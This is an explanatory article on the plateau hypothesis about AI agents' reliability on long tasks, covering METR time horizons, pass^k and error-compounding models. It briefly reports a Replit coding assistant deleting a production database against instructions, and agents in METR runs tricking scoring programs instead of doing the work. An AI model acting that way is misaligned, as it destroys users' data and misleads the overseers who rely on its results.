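# The plateau hypothesis: can current chatbot architectures do long workplace tasks reliably on their own?

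## What the plateau hypothesis says

The plateau hypothesis is the claim that AI agents built on today's language models will stop improving, or improve too slowly to matter, before companies can give them long office tasks without checking the results. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works through a task by itself in many steps. People who hold the hypothesis give different reasons for it, and some use the name for quite different predictions.

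The idea goes back to early 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT first ran a chatbot in a loop to pursue a goal unattended. The results were poor. Critics thought such failures were to be expected from a model trained to predict text, because each small mistake becomes part of the text it uses to predict its next step. By 2025 companies were selling agents, and critics raised the complaint again, this time with examples. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Thane Ruthenis made the general case in *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis wrote that software agents still failed once a codebase became complex enough, and that if language models had any real autonomy, even the crude AutoGPT of 2023 would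 have revealed it.

### From text predictor to agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer. Developers first train the model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it is not yet a chatbot because it may respond to a question with more questions.

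So in a second round of training, people or other models rate the model's answers, and the training adjusts the weights to make better-rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. The reward takes the least work to produce when it is a *checkable reward*, one that a program can compute, for instance by running code against its tests. Work whose quality has no quick automatic test, such as choosing a research direction, is a *judgment task*. Models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. The weights stay fixed after release. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because that text is still in its *context window*, the text it can read at one time.

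"Chatbot architecture" means a transformer trained to predict text, then trained further by feedback and reinforcement learning, whose weights stay fixed during use.

An *agent* is such a model run in a loop. The *harness*, or scaffold, is ordinary software that sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model's output can include a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message that requests no tool, which the harness treats as the final answer.

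Closing a company's monthly accounts is a good example of a long workplace task. A bookkeeper matches the ledgers against each other and against bank statements, records costs that have not been billed yet, moves entries posted to the wrong account, and reports the balances. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Mercor, turns this work into a test. The test uses ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end. Accountants wrote 160 tasks, with an average of about 14 yes-or-no grading criteria each.

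They also published excerpts from one run on a practice task set at a law firm that sometimes pays costs on a client's behalf. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, had to check the December ledger of these advances against the general ledger and find any costs in the wrong category, without a list of files to look at. It first requested a folder listing. On turn 3 it opened five sheets of the advances workbook, and on turn 4 the trial balance, a settlement summary and a folder of invoices from contract attorneys. On turn 8 it filtered the general ledger for one legal case, and on turn 13 it wrote and ran a short program to look for stray bills on other cases. On turn 19, after 41 tool calls, it answered that the two ledgers agreed at zero and that the only correction needed was to relabel $2,950.

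That answer met 11 of 24 criteria. It missed the error the accountants had built the task around. The firm had booked $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as its own expense when they belonged with the client advances. The agent had retrieved the relevant bills but never opened the addendum that authorised recovering those costs, and it took the zero balance as a sign that nothing needed moving. Each step looks sensible by itself, and the final message reads like competent work. A manager would have had to redo much of the job to find the problem, which is why "unsupervised" is the hard condition to meet in the hypothesis.

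A long task also differs from a long document. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task takes, how much text a model can read at once, and whether information survives from one step or session to the next. A monthly close can take a great many steps even if all the paperwork fits in the context window. Task length is usually measured by a *time horizon*, the amount of skilled human working time a task can take before an agent's predicted success falls to a stated rate, such as 50%. A human bookkeeper who missed the addendum in December would look for it in January, but an agent with fixed weights starts January exactly as it started December unless the harness gives it a note. Lasting improvement from experience after deployment, beyond what fits in the context window, is called *continual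 learning*.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, and *reliability* is how consistently it succeeds on repeated tasks of the same kind. Researchers measure capability with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and reliability with *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. Programmers like pass@k because a test suite can pick out a successful attempt. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, for work where consistency matters and no one can choose the best of several replies afterwards.

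An agent's measured reliability depends on whether it has to succeed every time or only once. If an agent gets a monthly close right 90% of the time and the tries are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting eight closes in a row right and a 99.999999% chance of getting at least one of the eight right.

That result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Another agent could also succeed 90% of the time by always getting nine companies right and always failing a tenth, whose books have some peculiarity. Averaged over the companies, its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90%. An employer would much prefer this agent, since they would only need to learn which company to keep away from it.

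Actual agents fall somewhere in between. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 61% on retail tasks with a single try and about 25% when all eight of eight tries had to succeed. If every try had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been 2%. The paper's own experiments on ten open models also showed that repeated tries do not behave like independent draws. Testers therefore can't safely calculate pass^k from a headline success rate and have to repeat the runs. With c successes in n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Six successes in eight runs give a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, and a pass@2 of 27/28, or 96%.

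The gap between the two measures helps show whether an agent is inconsistent at a set of tasks or unable to do them. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash had three attempts at each task. On one group of 48 tasks, it succeeded at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%, which is a reliability problem. On another group of 18, it never succeeded, so more consistency would not help.

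The accounting test shows both problems. In July 2026, the best pass@8 that Benchek and colleagues recorded was 21.5% and the best pass^8 was 2.6%. Most of the shortfall reflects a lack of capability rather than unreliability, since no model fully solved 93 of the 160 tasks in any run. The scores are also low because a pass requires meeting every criterion and the builders selected for material on which three leading models had scored badly. The leading model in July met 56.4% of the criteria. By November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, but on a revised set of 100 tasks, so the difference is not a clean measure of progress. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still gives as its top finding that frontier agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

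Rabanser and colleagues use a broader notion of reliability, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. Besides consistency, it covers robustness (whether a rephrased instruction or a tool fault derails the agent), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety (how bad its failures are). Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. An agent that fails every time gets full marks. This is deliberate, because the score is meant to separate reliability from capability, whereas pass^k mixes them.

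Two further rates describe how failure depends on task length. The *per-step error rate* is the chance that a single action introduces an error that will ruin the result if left uncorrected. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failure per unit of task length, given that the agent has not failed so far. Much of the argument over the hypothesis is about whether these rates will keep falling.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

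The strongest version is a **hard ceiling**, which no amount of scaling can pass. *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) uses computational complexity theory, which studies how much calculation a problem requires, to argue that language models can neither carry out nor verify agentic tasks beyond a certain complexity. If so, the success rate on some class of tasks would stay at zero through every new generation of models. Retries would not help, so pass@k would stay at zero however large k became, and a second copy of the model could not catch the first one's errors. It is unclear whether office work includes any such tasks, and whether a limit on the network still applies to an agent that can write and run its own programs, as the accounting agent did on turn 13.

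**Diminishing returns** is the economic version of the hypothesis, in which scores keep rising slowly but each gain costs more than the last, and funding eventually stops. Ruthenis expected progress to continue in ways increasingly detached from general usefulness, and thought that real-world returns might grow linearly while training costs grew exponentially. OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which includes a scenario in which progress stalls, offers a parallel with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The parallel fits diminishing returns better than a hard ceiling, because engineers did build supersonic airliners, but drag made them impractical for ordinary travel.

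The latest measurements fit poorly with that, at least for technical work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation group METR, reports fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research. It also reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. This complicates the argument for both sides, because scores on a test level off once the best agents have solved nearly all of it, whether or not the agents are still improving.

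A **partial ceiling** applies only to reliability, or only to ill-defined work, while other abilities keep growing. The main evidence for a ceiling on reliability comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who ran 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. They found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, with little difference between the leading developers' models. For ill-defined work, Ruthenis forecast that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond domains where results are easy to check. If there is a partial ceiling, pass@k should climb while pass^k lags, and agents should break records in mathematics and programming while someone still has to check the monthly close.

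This is probably the most defensible version, because impressive results in mathematics or code don't count against it. That also makes it easy to hold indefinitely. It becomes testable only if it specifies a number, such as a pass^8 score that agents will not have reached on a particular kind of work by a particular year. Small gains in reliability still count as progress. The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested predate the current leaders, so the flat trend they found describes the period up to early 2026.

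### Claims that resemble it

Three other claims often travel with the plateau hypothesis, and each can be true without it.

One argument for a plateau is that the gains from pretraining are slowing. Stanford's AI100 panel, which assesses the field every five years, said in November 2026 that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the largest models costs too much (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). But the panel expects progress to continue through smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

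Slow or unprofitable adoption is another. The panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", since its effect does not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Yet according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. Neither fact is much evidence of what agents can do. A firm may leave a capable agent unused because of liability or old software, and millions of people may use a chatbot every day without trusting it to do their accounts.

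A separate claim is that this kind of AI cannot reach general intelligence. Ruthenis believed this, but also expected reinforcement learning to turn language models into reliable tools for some fixed environments and tasks. Bookkeeping might well be one of those tasks. An agent that closed the books correctly every month for ten years would refute the plateau hypothesis for bookkeeping, but it would not settle whether this kind of AI can reach general intelligence.

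### What counts as a current architecture

The hypothesis applies only to current chatbot architectures. Under the definition above, a system counts as current if its network is a transformer trained in the usual way and its weights stay fixed while it is in use.

| Change to the system | Still a current architecture? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New training data, or more reinforcement learning | Yes | The network is of the same kind, and its weights are still fixed after release |
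| A harness with tools, retries and checks | Yes | Ordinary software does the extra work |
| A memory that saves notes and puts them back in the context window | Yes | It is part of the harness |
| A memory module that updates the weights during use | No | The model now changes with experience |
| A different kind of network in place of the transformer | No | The core design is new |

The meaning of the hypothesis depends on what counts as the current architecture. If the、harness of tools, notes and checks around the model is excluded, the hypothesis is true but trivial, because a bare model cannot open a spreadsheet. If the harness is included, the hypothesis is that nobody will find a version of it that makes these models dependable, which is far harder to establish. If weights that learn in use are included as well, it becomes a claim about neural networks in general. Ruthenis allowed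 that the missing ingredient might be a slight tweak to the existing design, but if slight tweaks count as new architectures, a sceptic could credit every success to a new architecture. The definition therefore has to be settled before the results come in.

Studies disagree about how much the harness matters in practice. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that it is often the limiting factor, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Benchek and colleagues found little effect in accounting. They moved eight models from a plain loop to a more elaborate harness that blocked repeated tool calls and could delegate to sub-agents, and the share of criteria met rose by 1.2 percentage points on average, or 0.3 without one outlier. Of the 74 failures they classified from the three best models, none was a failure to use a tool, and most were errors of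 reasoning. Neither harness contained checks specific to accounting, though, so the experiment didn't test whether a harness would help more if it prevented the agent from finishing before it had opened every addendum. When Khanal and colleagues added a memory to the harness, none of their ten models did better on long tasks, and some did worse.

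## How long a task AI agents can complete, and how this is measured

A fixed test can't show further improvement once agents score 100%. A time horizon has no such upper limit, because it measures the length of the tasks agents can complete, in hours of skilled human work. The evaluation group METR published the method in March 2025, and its chart is now the best-known evidence that agents are still improving. Many people read too much into the chart, and the values for recent models are much less precise than the smooth line through them suggests.

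### From test runs to hours

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The version in *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to at most 30 hours. The instructions state exactly what the result must be, and a program checks it.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they earn $50 to $100 an hour plus performance bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else who tried the task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts,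 which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. For 29% of the tasks, there was no usable time, often because nobody succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Each agent then attempts every task about six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them. METR now has a human time and a success rate for each task, and fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the success rates:

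p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit uses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. It had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the formula predicts 98% success on a one-minute task, 50% on a twelve-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. Predicted success therefore declines gradually over a wide range of task lengths, with no sudden drop at the 50% horizon.

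METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explained in a January note that two numbers determine the whole curve, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten it and lower an agent's 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be distorted by a few broken ones. The formula would give Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable.

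### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

It also does not mean that the agent can replace an employee for two hours. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. A bookkeeper who has closed the same company's accounts for years may need twenty minutes for something that takes an outsider two hours, and the agent's score reflects the outsider's time. METR also does not count a series of separate short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a new problem.

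The "50%" also doesn't show whether an agent is inconsistent at every task or dependable at half of them. According to METR, the answer is somewhere in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

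The curve also compares different tasks with each other rather than following the risk of failure through a single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that reading it as the risk within a task requires an extra assumption, roughly that the opening stretch of a long task goes the same way as a short task. This assumption failed in the paper's controlled test.

### The trend since 2019

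In a March 2025 paper, METR found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its January 2026 revision, METR left that long-run figure unchanged but estimated faster growth for recent years. The growth rates in the last column below follow from the doubling times.

| Task suite | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
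| Original, 170 tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, with longer tasks | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The change from 165 to 131 days came mostly from the choice of tasks. With the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR called the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The 95% interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days. The two suites share 155 tasks, so neither is an independent check on the other.

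These are some of the 50% horizons behind the trend. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January revision, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a March 2026 post by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
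| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January values are therefore slightly too high, and the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was somewhat larger than the table shows.

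On 20 November 2026 METR published the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which includes tasks far longer than any in the earlier suites and open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the open-ended tasks than on coding. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for the main numbers: horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal gives no confidence interval for either figure, so they deserve less weight than the ones in the tables.

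They do fit the earlier results. At one doubling every 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would grow to 40 hours by about the middle of August. It's harder to say whether growth sped up or slowed down during the year. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days measured since 2024 and shorter than the 131 days measured since 2023, and all three figures depend on the tasks and the starting year.

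In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. Doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

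### Why the latest values are so uncertain

Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The upper end is also more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite, so it comes from extending the curve past the data.

The cause is a shortage of hard tasks. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With so few failures left, the fit barely distinguishes a strong agent from a much stronger one. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The work-week figure in November therefore depends entirely on the longer tasks that METR has added since.

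The human times are imprecise too, especially for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that it rated at eight hours or more. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors inflate the top of the range, because the tasks rated longest tend to be overestimates. Barry's best guess was that correcting for this would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

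Other errors make the estimated time horizons too short. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, and the people who gave up or got it wrong might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (29 November 2026), took failed attempts into account and got horizons 28% to 47% higher. The speed bonus also shortens the recorded times.

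The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. Agents sometimes fail tasks that take a person only a minute or two. The logistic formula assigns such failures a very low probability, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. Barry tested this by counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this would make it a better agent, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. When Barry tried other reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%, and their 80% horizons, which matter more to someone who cares about reliability, rose by up to 100%.

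A handful of tasks can change a model's measured horizon by hours. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from five public machine-learning tasks in a group called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 solved one of these tasks on every attempt, though Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry attributed the gap to the model's particular strength at optimisation problems. Barry still considered the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

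Given these uncertainties, the true figure behind an estimate of "about 12 hours" could be 7 hours or 20. A comparison between two models released a few months apart means little.

### Why the doubling time holds up better

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

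Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every human time were twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double, for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 alike, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grows with task length can change it. For example, if experts exaggerate long tasks more than short ones, so that the true time rises only as the recorded time to the power 0.8, a doubling that seems to take 131 days really takes 164. Growth would then be slower, but far from a plateau. An error of this kind could also make growth look slower than it is. If METR put stronger people on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened.

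Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, asked whether equal steps on METR's scale represent equal steps in difficulty. They used item-response theory, the statistical method behind standardised exams, which estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of correct answers. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve (a spline) and fitted it to the results.

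The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. To check that the bend was real, the researchers repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their two models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy.

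This mostly doesn't undermine the trend, even though GPT-4's successors passed through exactly that range. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the points lay almost exactly on METR's original chart, so the chart may represent ability better than time. Their correction changes the horizons mainly for models of GPT-4's era, and the different methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

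Their warning that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours is more relevant to a plateau. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply without much improvement in the agents. If difficulty instead rises steeply, horizons will stall even though the agents keep improving at the same rate. Researchers would therefore need to check a bend in the chart against the agents' estimated ability before calling it a plateau.

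### Other kinds of work

METR has also estimated horizons in domains outside its main set of software tasks, and found similar exponential trends but very different absolute levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a horizon of hours in one kind of work may have a horizon of minutes or seconds in another. An agent's horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether it can close a company's monthly accounts.

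The time horizon may not be a useful measure for some work, because it makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for an AI. An agent that can port a large program, for example, may be unable to handle a two-minute phone call to an annoyed client. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed had little relation to whether the AI succeeded. They also cite an April 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

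Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real ones. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with companies' records of their own research work and found the estimates 33 to 41 times too high at 80% success.

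The recent speed-up may be similarly narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. According to the paper, progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated in the same way.

### What the trend says about a plateau

METR's measurements up to November 2026 show no slowdown on well-specified software tasks. Over three and a half years, the longest time horizon grew from a few minutes to about a work week, and the models still fit the definition of a current architecture. This is strong evidence against a hard ceiling anywhere in that range, at least for this kind of task. A critic who blamed AutoGPT's failures in 2023 on a basic limit of text prediction would now have to place that limit at much longer tasks.

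The trend is weaker evidence about what comes next. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models of progress to the January data and found that they fit equally well but made very different predictions. METR rejects an S-shaped growth curve, which would level off, because no slowdown has appeared yet. It also notes that the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different predictions of where it levels off. The chart would look the same as it does now even if a plateau were two doublings away.

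METR's chart also plots horizons only against release dates, leaving out the money and computing power that went into each model. Each doubling may have required far more of both than the last, so someone who expects diminishing returns can accept every point on the chart.

For unsupervised work, the biggest gap is at high success rates, because a company that wants to stop checking an agent's work needs something like 99%. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so METR expects the horizon at higher success rates to grow in much the same way. This may well be right, but it extrapolates from two numbers that come from the same fitted curve.

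## How errors add up over many steps

Getting from METR's 80% horizon to one at 99% takes a theory of how the risk of failure builds up as a task gets longer. The best-known theory is also the gloomiest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" for a debate at New York University in March 2023. ("Autoregressive" describes a model that produces text piece by piece and reads its own output as it goes.) If each step goes wrong with probability e, and a single wrong step ruins the result, the chance of getting through n steps is

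(1 − e)^n

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step then finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is undisputed, but the argument assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that the error rate is constant across steps, and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

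The strength of the argument also depends on what counts as a step. LeCun's steps were tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and that version of the argument is hard to reconcile with how reasoning models perform. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao gave chains of simple arithmetic to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one experiment it wrote about 144 tokens per step, or roughly 3,500 for a chain of 24 steps. If it had made a fatal error every hundred tokens, it would almost never have completed such a chain correctly. In another experiment it got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs, which implies about one fatal error per 25,000 tokens. Evidently, errors in most tokens either don't matter or can be corrected later. The argument is harder to dismiss when a step is a larger action, such as opening a file or posting an entry to a ledger.

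### A half-life for agents

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the question of what a step is by measuring length in minutes of human work. In this model the hazard rate stays the same from the first minute of a task to the last, which makes success fall exponentially with length, like the amount of a radioactive element. METR's 50% horizon h becomes the agent's half-life:

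success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting the right-hand side equal to p and taking logarithms gives the horizon at any other success rate p, t = h × ln p / ln 0.5. The multiplier on h is 0.322 for 80% and 0.0145 for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

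On this model, systems eventually reach high reliability on tasks of a given length, but later than they reach 50% reliability. The 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts it about six doublings behind. Ord used METR's original doubling time of seven months and estimated the delay at roughly four years. At the 3.6 months reported in November 2026, it would be 22 months. These estimates hold only if the hazard rate keeps halving on schedule, which proponents of the plateau hypothesis doubt.

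The model makes a prediction that anyone can check against METR's two published horizons. The figures for GPT-5 come from the LessWrong user tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, and belong to METR's original set of tasks. (The revised set later gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours.)

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life | 80% horizon reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
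| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes | a little over 1 hour |

The first mismatch with the half-life model is small enough to be noise, as Ord said at the time. The others are larger, and all are in the same direction. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times. In METR's newer data, Zhao found that the 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon for nine of the ten strongest models.

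Part of the gap for Opus 4.6 comes from its failures on very easy tasks. When Barry counted those failures as successes, the ratio rose from about 0.1 to roughly 0.25, still below 0.32.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks of the same length

Tasks of the same length clearly differ in risk, but the half-life model treats them as equally risky. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and failed in all six on about another third. If each run had been a coin flip, each of those outcomes would have occurred on only one task in 64. So a 50% success rate at a given length mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, with random slips deciding the rest.

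Mixing tasks with different half-lives is enough on its own to produce the misses in the table. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes. The 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the hazard rate is constant within each task.

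Models can even do better on longer tasks than on shorter ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noticed that the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but on about half of those lasting four to sixteen. Both groups contain few tasks, so this is partly luck. Nguyen and Fithian provide stronger evidence, having found that success rates were flat for tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes. Under the half-life model, an agent that succeeds on 93% of three-minute tasks should succeed on only about half of thirty-minute ones.

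An agent that has done a particular job correctly before is more likely to do it correctly again than its average score implies, which is better news for employers than the compounding formula suggests. If the half-life model were right for every task, doing a task four times would be as risky as doing one task that is four times as long. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time would then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which that length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4.

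### What nobody knows about 99%

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had replaced the exponential curve with a Weibull curve, which has an extra shape parameter. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard rate, and a shape below 1 gives one that falls as the task goes on. The estimated shape was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout the task, but the shape had hardly changed over the years.

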